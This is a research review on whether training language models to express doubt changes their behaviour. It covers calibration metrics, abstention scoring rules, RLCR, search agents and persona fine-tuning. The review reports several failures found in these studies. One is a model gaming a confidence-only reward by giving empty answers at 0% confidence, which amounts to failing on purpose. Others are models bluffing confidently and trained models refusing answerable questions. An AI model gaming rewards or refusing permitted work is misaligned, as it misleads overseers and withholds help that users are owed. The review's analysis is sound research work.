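# Does training models to express fallibility change how they act?

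## What it would mean for expressed doubt to change behaviour

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and companies then train them further to work as assistants. They often state falsehoods in the same tone as facts. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

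Training a model to express fallibility means training it to present itself as possibly wrong. The model might write "probably", give its confidence as 60%, reply "I don't know" or admit a mistake. This training can change a model's wording without changing its conduct. For example, an assistant might write "I may be wrong about which folder you mean" and then delete the folder anyway.

### Forms of expressed fallibility and how models learn them

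Uncertainty can be expressed in words or numbers. Words are vague. Ulmer and colleagues report that people who say "possible" may mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. Numbers are easier to extract and to check against results, which has shaped the research. Of the 53 papers in the survey, 61% used numbers. About 78% elicited uncertainty by prompting an existing model, while 14% used fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention signals that are easier to miss, such as leaving out doubtful details and asking a question back.

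Training by example usually starts with an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Researchers may ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. They then write the estimate into the answer, as a figure or a phrase, and train the model on the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of rewriting, which gives an editor model sentences, their confidence levels and a menu of suitable phrases, with an instruction not to add factual content. The rewritten text makes the same claims with different degrees of assurance, so a model could learn to imitate it perfectly and still answer every question it answered before.

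Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that some methods reward an accurate confidence figure, which a rule outside the model must then turn into a decision. Others reward the decision to answer or abstain. If a model abstains more after the second kind of training, that is not evidence that expressing doubt changes behaviour, because the training rewarded the decision directly.

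Developers also give models a character by training them on first-person examples of how that character talks. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to study what a model learns from how it talks about itself.

### Acts that could follow

Actions are better evidence of doubt than hedged wording, because acting on doubt usually has a downside and hedging has none. A model that abstains gives up the chance to answer correctly. A search takes time or money, and asking the user a question interrupts the task. A model that can choose its stake can bet less on an answer that is likely to be wrong. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions with tools and sees their results, can stop before an irreversible step or revise its plan when a test fails.

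A researcher can work out from such choices what probability of being right would justify them. A model that rates an answer at 99% and then gives up a lot to have it checked is behaving as if the probability were lower. The probability implied by the model's choices is its revealed confidence, as distinct from the stated confidence in its text.

More caution is not always an improvement. A model loses correct answers if it abstains on questions it would have got right, or if it drops a correct answer because a user objects without giving evidence. A useful experiment therefore records in which cases the model became more cautious, as well as by how much.

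### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that models learn to express fallibility as a style, much as they might learn to write formally, and make the same choices as before. Research on personas makes this plausible. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers prompted models to adopt particular traits. The models' descriptions of themselves changed as intended, but their behaviour on tests of risk-taking and sycophancy changed little. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found that personas altered what models said about themselves, but for nine of eleven models the self-descriptions still failed to predict behaviour when researchers measured the two in separate sessions. Both studies used prompts, however, and training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. When researchers in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their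 own behaviour, the behaviour changed too. That training had nothing to do with doubt, but it shows that training models to describe themselves can also change how they act.

A second hypothesis is that a model uses the same internal estimate of whether it is right both to state its confidence and to decide whether to answer, search or stop. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports evidence of such a link in existing models. A model's confidence, measured beforehand, helped predict whether it would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the question's difficulty and the threshold in the instructions.

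Training a model to express doubt would not necessarily change how it acts. In a heating system where one sensor controls both the boiler and a wall display, correcting the display doesn't affect the boiler, but replacing the sensor affects both. Similarly, fine-tuning might only change how the model puts its estimate of its own fallibility into words. Its actions would change if the training altered that estimate or how the model uses it. This distinction is probably the most important one for interpreting the experiments, because a correlation between words and actions before fine-tuning doesn't show whether fine-tuning the words would change the actions.

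The third hypothesis is that the words instil general self-doubt. A model that has learned to describe itself as unreliable might act that way, even on tasks it does well. The main reason to take this seriously is a finding by Wu and colleagues. They trained models on everyday reactions written from the perspective of someone who believes they are incapable, and the models then replied "I don't know" more often to questions they could answer.

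The hypotheses make different predictions about a model after training, compared with the same model before it:

| Hypothesis | Questions it would get right | Questions it would get wrong | A user objects without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned style | More hedging, same acts | More hedging, same acts | More apologetic wording, same rate of giving way |
| Shared estimate, improved by training | Few extra abstentions or searches | Many more abstentions or searches | Gives way mainly where confidence was already low |
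| General self-doubt | More abstentions and searches | More abstentions and searches | Gives way more often everywhere |

The total number of abstentions is not enough to tell the last two rows apart. Different hypotheses may also hold for different models, or for different acts of the same model. For example, training could improve a model's decisions about whether to abstain without changing its decisions about whether to stop a failing plan.

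### Hedging as a convention of language

People hedge for many reasons besides doubt, such as to be polite, to defer to someone of higher rank or to avoid blame. A model trained on human text learns these habits along with the phrases, so its hedging need not match which answers it gets right.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese, with no later training as an assistant. They gave it passages about real and invented historical events and measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for the invented events, so the model's internal statistics did separate the two. But the model used markers of ignorance at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what real doubt would produce.

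The training text seems to explain this. Officials in the classics open with phrases like "This foolish minister does not know", then give detailed, confident advice. The model reproduced the formula when a question resembled its sources, but had no template for other questions. Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese models. The English models hedged about 4% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese models almost never hedged. None of the eight models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions, although six of them internally represented real and invented events differently.

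The reversal in the Classical Chinese model is the weaker part of this result, because it rests on seven snapshots of a single training run. The researchers also used a crude method, counting keywords, and their largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants. The study does establish that a model can produce humble phrases at a steady rate unrelated to its own errors.

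Assistants with full commercial training also respond to social convention. Ulmer and colleagues asked six of them the same 250 trivia questions while varying the imagined relationship between speaker and listener. In a neutral setting, most models gave no sign of uncertainty, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers, even though the questions were no harder.

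A model's phrasing can also change with little change in substance. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, asked eight models about 104 topics, phrasing each request in five ways. They counted expressions such as "I think" and, separately, had two other models judge which sentences took a position. Under a neutral prompt, most of the eight used almost no first-person phrases, yet between 27% and 48% of their substantive sentences took a position. By contrast, when the request changed from expert opinion to the model's own view, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first-person phrases rose by 47 percentage points as a share of all attributions, while its position-taking sentences rose by only 9 points. Across all eight models, the two changes did tend to occur together, with a rank correlation of 0.95. So "I think" usually gives some information about stance, but stance still needs to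 be measured directly.

### What calibration measures

Researchers most often judge expressed uncertainty by its calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers that it rates at 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of departures from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

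ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score is the average, over individual answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. Lower is better on both measures.

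A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 70% of the time overall, it can give every answer 70% confidence and get an ECE of zero. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) illustrate the general point with two very different predictors that are both calibrated, though only one is informative. The Brier score does depend on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

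Neither measure accounts for how the model words its answers. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions, gets exactly 35 right and phrases every reply as "The answer is X". The model is perfectly calibrated, but someone who sees only the replies can't tell that it is unsure. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found a version of this problem in practice. They compared how decisively 16 models worded their claims with how consistently they repeated those claims in 20 further attempts. The match was generally poor, and techniques designed to align confidence with accuracy sometimes made it worse.

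Both measures also leave out what the model does. Calibration helps whoever uses the model's probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states formally that a decision maker who takes calibrated probabilities at face value, and chooses the best action on that basis, receives on average the payoff that the probabilities imply. But the model that produced the probabilities may not use them when it makes its own choices.

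### The break-even rule for answering

A simple scoring rule makes this gap visible. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)k on average. This is more than zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to test whether models' choices match their stated confidence. With k = 4, the threshold is 80%.

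Suppose two models each draft answers to 100 questions, give every draft a 70% chance of being correct, and are right on 70 of them. The first submits all its drafts and scores 70 − (30 × 4) = −50. The second abstains on every question and scores 0, the best possible score for a model that cannot tell its correct drafts from its incorrect ones. Both models have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, so neither calibration measure distinguishes them.

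Suppose two more models are also right on 70 drafts but give more informative figures. Each rates 60 drafts at 90% and is right on 54 of them, and rates the other 40 at 40% and is right on 16. The table gives the scores of all four models, including their scores when a mistake loses only 1 point and the threshold falls to 50%.

| Stated confidence | Drafts submitted | ECE | Brier score | Points at k = 4 | Points at k = 1 |
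|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | All 100 | 0 | 0.21 | −50 | 40 |
| 70% on all | None | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | All 100 | 0 | 0.15 | −50 | 40 |
| 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | The 60 rated at 90% | 0 | 0.15 | 30 | 48 |

The third model has better figures than the first but scores the same, because it never acts on them. The second model looks prudent at k = 4, but if it keeps abstaining at k = 1, it gives up 40 points. A model that uses its confidence should change its behaviour as the stakes change, so a high abstention rate at a single penalty cannot show that a model is using its confidence.

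Real models can show the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues tested ten on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 points or more. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest ECE of the ten, at 0.474, though that is still poor by any ordinary standard. It also had the lowest agreement with the break-even rule, making the choice its stated confidence implied only 12% of the time. High agreement wouldn't prove good judgement, because a model that answered every question with 100% stated confidence would agree with the rule perfectly.

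Conventional tests set the penalty k at zero, so the threshold is also zero and a guess can never do worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models bluff. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the break-even rule solved for k. A target of 50% implies a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3 and 90% a penalty of 9. They use "behavioral calibration" to mean a model's success at answering or abstaining according to the target. An examiner can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without the model reporting a probability.

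A model needs more than accurate confidence estimates to follow a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must have a usable estimate of being right, and it must apply the threshold to that estimate. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) adds other reasons a sound estimate may fail to guide the model's choice. For example, the stakes may distort the model's belief, or the model may misjudge what each action will lead to. A study that finds training improves stated confidence but leaves behaviour unchanged is therefore ambiguous. The model may have learned only a style of speaking, or it may have a sound estimate but not use it to decide how to act.

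An increase in abstention is also ambiguous. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models at a target of 75%. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise in that case, but without the line it had plenty, and the stricter target still lowered it by 5.5 points. More capable models may respond better. Moon notes that four leading models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the target rose, though at targets of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

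## Training models to state confidence or withhold answers

Training can reward either what a model says, such as a confidence figure, or what it does, such as withholding an answer. To find out whether training one changes the other, researchers have to measure the one they didn't train, and few studies do this fully.

### Adding "I am unsure" to an answer

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model a correct answer to every question, so the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this by training a model to state whether it was sure of its answer. They tested the model on every question in a training set, then wrote new training examples that gave the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

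A model trained this way answers before it says whether it is sure, so it doesn't have to withhold anything. But when the researchers calculated accuracy on the questions the model didn't refuse, they counted "I am unsure" as a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets and tested them on a sixth. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method produced models whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, even on the unfamiliar dataset. They also tested the models on three sets of questions that have no valid answer, such as questions about made-up concepts. Models trained with their method refused 87% to 99% of these questions, while models given ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%.

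Those refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on such questions. According to the caption, the results also come from "R-Tuning-R", apparently a variant in which the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. If so, the training examples showed the model how to withhold an answer as well as how to express uncertainty.

Another result hints that the words affected the answers. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues chose the "sure" and "unsure" labels by asking the model each question ten times and measuring how much its answers varied. This model answered more accurately than one given ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that learning to predict certainty changes the internal states from which the model answers. That would fit the idea of a shared estimate, but the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model got better at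 deciding whether to answer.

### Rewarding an honest probability

R-Tuning gives a model only two levels of certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to report a probability. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

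R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p, and −q² with probability 1 − p. The average reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The loss term (q − p)² is zero only when the reported confidence q equals p, the answer's true probability of being right, so the model does best by reporting p. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model reports 70%, but 0.40 if it reports 100%. An answer with a 20% chance earns at most 0.04 on average.

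This result depends on the choice of scoring rule. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues showed this problem with a toy task in which a model saw a few draws from five options and guessed the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On a realistic set of questions, though, the logarithmic version did not do this, and its accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower.

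The RLCR reward never makes abstaining worthwhile. A reply that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if it states 0% confidence, and an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average. A useful test would therefore give a model trained with RLCR the option to abstain and penalize its mistakes. If it abstained more selectively than before the training, then learning to state its confidence would have changed a behavior that was not trained. Damani and colleagues did not run this test.

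### What the calibration reward changed

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many of the answers uncertain. They compared several rewards, including rewards for confidence alone and for abstention. The table also includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

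| What the reward scored | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Confidence only, training the whole reply | 0% | 0.00 | – |
| Confidence only, training the text after the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Correctness, with part credit for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. In an experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with nearly the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning. The HotpotQA model was also better calibrated on six datasets that it had not trained on, with an error of 0.21 against 0.46 for correctness-only training. An error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each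 other.

The stated confidence was useful for choosing among answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a plain majority vote. But the researchers' program, rather than the model, did the weighting, and the model stated its confidence after each answer, too late to affect it.

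The rewards for confidence alone come closer to testing whether training a model's words changes its actions. When the researchers applied such a reward to the whole reply, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. These replies were perfectly calibrated but useless, and the model's behaviour changed only because failing on purpose was the easiest way to earn the reward. When the researchers applied the reward only to the text after the answer, that text changed a great deal, but the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model from which it started. However, the model had no opportunity to abstain.

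The abstention reward was used to test the reverse, whether training a model to withhold answers changes the confidence it states. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, so the best policy was to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%. The researchers then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Abstention training improved stated confidence slightly compared with correctness-only training. Calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.37, and the confidence figures separated right from wrong answers somewhat better.

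It moved them no further because the reward favours answering at both 51% and 99% confidence, which gives the model no incentive to learn the difference. According to Damani and colleagues, abstention training teaches a model only whether its internal confidence exceeds a threshold. Getting a graded probability requires separate training.

### Confidence in agents that use tools

An agent has more ways to act on doubt than a model that only answers questions. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first studied how tools affect agents' stated confidence. On one dataset, training a 3-billion-parameter model to search the web raised its average confidence from about 88% to 95% on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. Tools that run code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, plausibly because faulty code often produces an error message, while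 a web search nearly always returns something.

The researchers then trained search agents to report calibrated confidence. The RLCR reward reduced calibration error sharply but often damaged accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The reward formula suggests that this happens because RLCR gives models little incentive to improve on hard questions. A model that accurately reports its chance p of being correct earns an average reward of p², so raising that chance from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01, compared with 0.05 under ordinary correctness training.

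Xuan and colleagues changed the reward so that a right answer always earns at least 1 point and a wrong one never earns more than 0:

- right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

If both weights equal β, an honest report is still optimal and earns p + βp² on average. The added p keeps the incentive to find the right answer strong even when success is unlikely. With this reward, accuracy was close to or slightly above that of ordinary search agents, and calibration error fell by up to 68%.

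That largest improvement came from a set of questions outside the training data. The trained agents were also better calibrated when the researchers replaced the local search engine with live web search. Separate training on mathematics with code improved calibration there too, although the error remained above 0.5 on the hardest problems. These tests measured accuracy and stated confidence, so they don't show whether the agents searched more when they were unsure or stopped sooner when they were sure.

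MASH, one of the comparison methods, instead scored agents' actions, penalising unnecessary searches. This encourages agents to search or abstain according to what they already know. Compared with agents without the penalty, the calibration error of their stated confidence fell in five of the nine model and dataset combinations and rose in four.

Confidence in each step is also an unreliable guide to whether a longer task will succeed. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and reports both figures accurately. The run succeeds 80% of the time if the two steps always fail together, but only 60% of the time if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success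 better than the step number alone.

### Admitting ignorance of invented terms

Some training teaches models to answer one part of a question and decline another, rather than state a probability or refuse the whole question. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built the HypoTermInstruct dataset for this purpose. Many of its questions combine a real term with an invented one. The researchers checked that the invented terms did not appear in three search engines or in a large collection of training text. Three larger models then wrote replies that explain the real term and admit that the other is unknown. The dataset has 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions, including ordinary questions about real terms.

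A model that says it doesn't recognise a term, and then doesn't describe it, has both admitted ignorance and withheld a false answer, so these replies make it hard to separate what a model says from what it does. It would be more useful to know whether models also do this when they lack knowledge about real things.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B, in versions with and without earlier training as assistants. They trained each version under 100 different settings, with and without the new examples, for a total of 800 runs. The new examples replaced about 13% of the general training data, so the total amount of data stayed the same.

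On new invented terms from topics outside the training set, Gemma's median score rose by about 25%, but Llama's rose by only 0.2% to 1.2%. These questions had the same format as the training examples. The main test in a different format was FactScore, which checks individual factual claims in longer texts. Gains there were consistent but small, between 0.4% and 0.9%.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel found that the models did not become generally unwilling to answer. On questions about real terms, explicit statements of ignorance rose by between 0.1% and 1.8%, but replies that ignored the terms fell by more, so substantive answers increased slightly overall. This counts against general self-doubt as an explanation. The training had some drawbacks, including slightly lower scores on a test of general knowledge and, for the versions without earlier assistant training, on a safety test.

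The researchers also examined how the probabilities of possible next words changed from layer to layer in the models. In one example about a public figure, a false occupation became likely in the later layers of models with and without the new training. The final layers then made it less likely in the trained model and more likely in the other. This suggests that the training changed how the model used information it already had, though one example can't establish that the training usually works this way.

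### Learning when to abstain

Training a model to abstain is worthwhile only if it works better than alternatives that need fewer resources. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared several approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. Each question came with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0, which is the break-even rule on a different scale.

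One approach stated the threshold in the prompt. Another used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. Two more left the answering model unchanged and filtered its answers afterwards. The first, a confidence filter, prompted the original model to say whether its answer was true, converted the response into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The second, a learned selector, did the same but used a separate copy of the model that had been trained to recognise correct answers.

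The reinforcement-learning versions were trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and every method was then tested at 65% and 85%. The table gives average results on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and average scores on NQ-Open, a different dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Errors among those answers | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
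| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model answered far fewer questions than it did with prompting, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. But on TriviaQA, the training did no better than filtering the original model's answers. Terven and colleagues also compared four versions of the training, but the results were inconclusive because the differences varied between runs.

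The trained model hardly responded to the stakes. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by about 2 percentage points. The reduction was almost the same in a version trained with a reward that ignored the stated threshold. The model seems to have learned to be more cautious overall, without learning how much caution each threshold required.

The training method may partly explain this. The algorithm compares the reward for each reply with the average reward for other replies to the same question. If every sampled reply is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The model learns how much mistakes matter only when it answers in some samples and abstains in others. Each run also used only 504 questions, so training on a larger scale might succeed.

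The selector's advantage on TriviaQA held across all three training runs. On NQ-Open, every method scored below a model that always abstained. The selector had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones on that dataset, but its probabilities were not accurate enough for the thresholds. The study did not measure how confident the trained models would say they were, so it doesn't show whether learning to abstain changed their stated confidence.

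### Acting on questions that nobody can answer

Most questions in these experiments had answers that a better-informed model could have given. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) instead asked models about nearly unpredictable events, such as whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Twelve frontier models played an analyst advising a client. They could answer with a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment.

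The main set had 40 cases, balanced so that chance accuracy was 50%, with dates after the models' training data ended. Aggarwal showed the models increasing amounts of market data:

| What the model saw | Commitment rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

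The panel gave the models little useful information. Their committed forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The models had no trouble reading the data. In a related experiment, they answered nearly every question that could be answered from a panel, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, and made one error in 859 answers.

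To test whether the panel's content mattered, Aggarwal used a separate set of 24 events and replaced figures in the panel with values for the same asset from other dates. The replacements were consistent with one another, so the models could not detect the change from the panel. Commitment was 37.6% with real figures, 38.3% when only the technical indicators were replaced, and 36.8% when the whole panel was replaced, compared with a baseline of 24.5%. Parts of the paper describe this baseline as having no panel, but the methods section lists a price and a few indicators for it.

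The models behind these averages differed widely. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed in 4.2% of baseline cases, 62.5% with real figures and 70.8% with invented indicators. Four models never committed, although one of them mostly gave replies that the analysis could not parse. Three others nearly always committed in every condition, and the remaining two responded weakly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also swapped places on another set of questions, so the results don't support a stable ranking of models.

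The stated probabilities changed much less than the decisions. As the evidence increased in the main experiment, the commitment rate rose by 48 percentage points, while the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Aggarwal interprets this as a failure to act on a sensible belief. But the instructions invited the models to give their "best directional probabilistic call", and a model that answers "52%" has disclosed its uncertainty to the client. If only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The market panels clearly changed which option the models chose, but most of those choices were less reckless than the headline figure suggests.

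When Aggarwal told the models to decide, before acting, whether the question was knowable, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. A placebo instruction of the same length, which told them to be thorough and diligent, reduced it only to 47.6%. With the full panel, the models classified 90% of the questions as unpredictable and almost never committed after doing so. But Wang and colleagues found that telling models to use their stated confidence to avoid penalties made almost no difference. Asking for a judgement about the question may work better than asking a model to apply a threshold to a number, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

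### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Each example included reasoning and then a decision to answer or decline. Half of the unanswerable cases came with a detailed but irrelevant panel of data. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the panel did settle the question, so that the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

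On the original 40 market questions, the trained model never committed at any level of evidence, and it still answered all the matching questions that the data could settle. The larger frontier models committed at a rate of 54.0%, but comparing the trained model with them doesn't measure how much the training changed it. Some of its decisions not to commit were also poor. When it saw only two prices, it chose to search in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search could reveal the future.

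The behaviour carried over to questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and the weather, with some variation between training runs. Aggarwal also tested whether the model had simply learned to decline any question about the future, using answerable questions about future events, such as whether a timer would ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as the result of a covered die. The model answered 95.8% of the answerable questions and declined all of the unanswerable ones.

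The model was much less reliable when the required format left no room to reason before deciding. In most runs it still avoided committing to an answer, but often by calling the search tool instead of declining. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%. One model, trained on 24 fewer examples, answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and the weather and gave a definite probability each time.

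The model's stated confidence did not improve along with its decisions. Under the restrictive format, its confidence averaged 84.0% on answerable questions, but it was right only 57.2% of the time. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, so they showed the model when to decline but not how to express intermediate levels of confidence.

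## Training models to speak as if they were incapable

The methods described so far trained models on factual questions, so the same examples showed a model both how to express doubt and how to answer. Wu and colleagues trained only how the models speak, using examples of how a person with a particular view of themselves reacts to everyday events, such as a late bus. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks, including factual questions and math problems.

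The design is based on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, their rules for living, what they remember, how they explain events and whether they try. If a language model learns only the wording of the immediate thoughts, its other responses should change in no particular direction. If it learns a gloomy tone, they should shift equally towards all negative beliefs. If it learns something that works like the belief itself, they should shift towards that belief in particular.

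### How the training worked

Wu and colleagues used three pairs of opposing beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. They combined 173 everyday situations, adapted from a psychiatrist's clinical cases, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" For each of 343 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a short first-person reply reflecting each belief, plus an emotionally neutral one. The training sets for the six beliefs therefore differed only in their replies. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of replies.

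The researchers trained ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each belief, they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the model's original weights unchanged. This gave six versions of every model. The training instructions described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

### Spread to other kinds of response

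To see how far the training's effects spread, the researchers wrote a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. They took the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, so the models didn't write replies of their own. Nine clinicians who did not know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.

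The main analysis covered five kinds of response that the models were not trained to give: general statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. In all ten models, the trained belief's share of choices on these items rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

A change of tone explains only part of this. The trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the choices that shared its tone, positive or negative, whereas a change of tone alone would have given it 33%. The exception was the unlovable versions, whose choices moved further towards "worthless". Training on the neutral replies did not produce the same pattern, but it raised choices of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points in the three models that received it.

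The spread was smaller when the same sentences appeared in another format. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Removing the counselling instructions or replacing them with a standard assistant prompt also reduced the spread, to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

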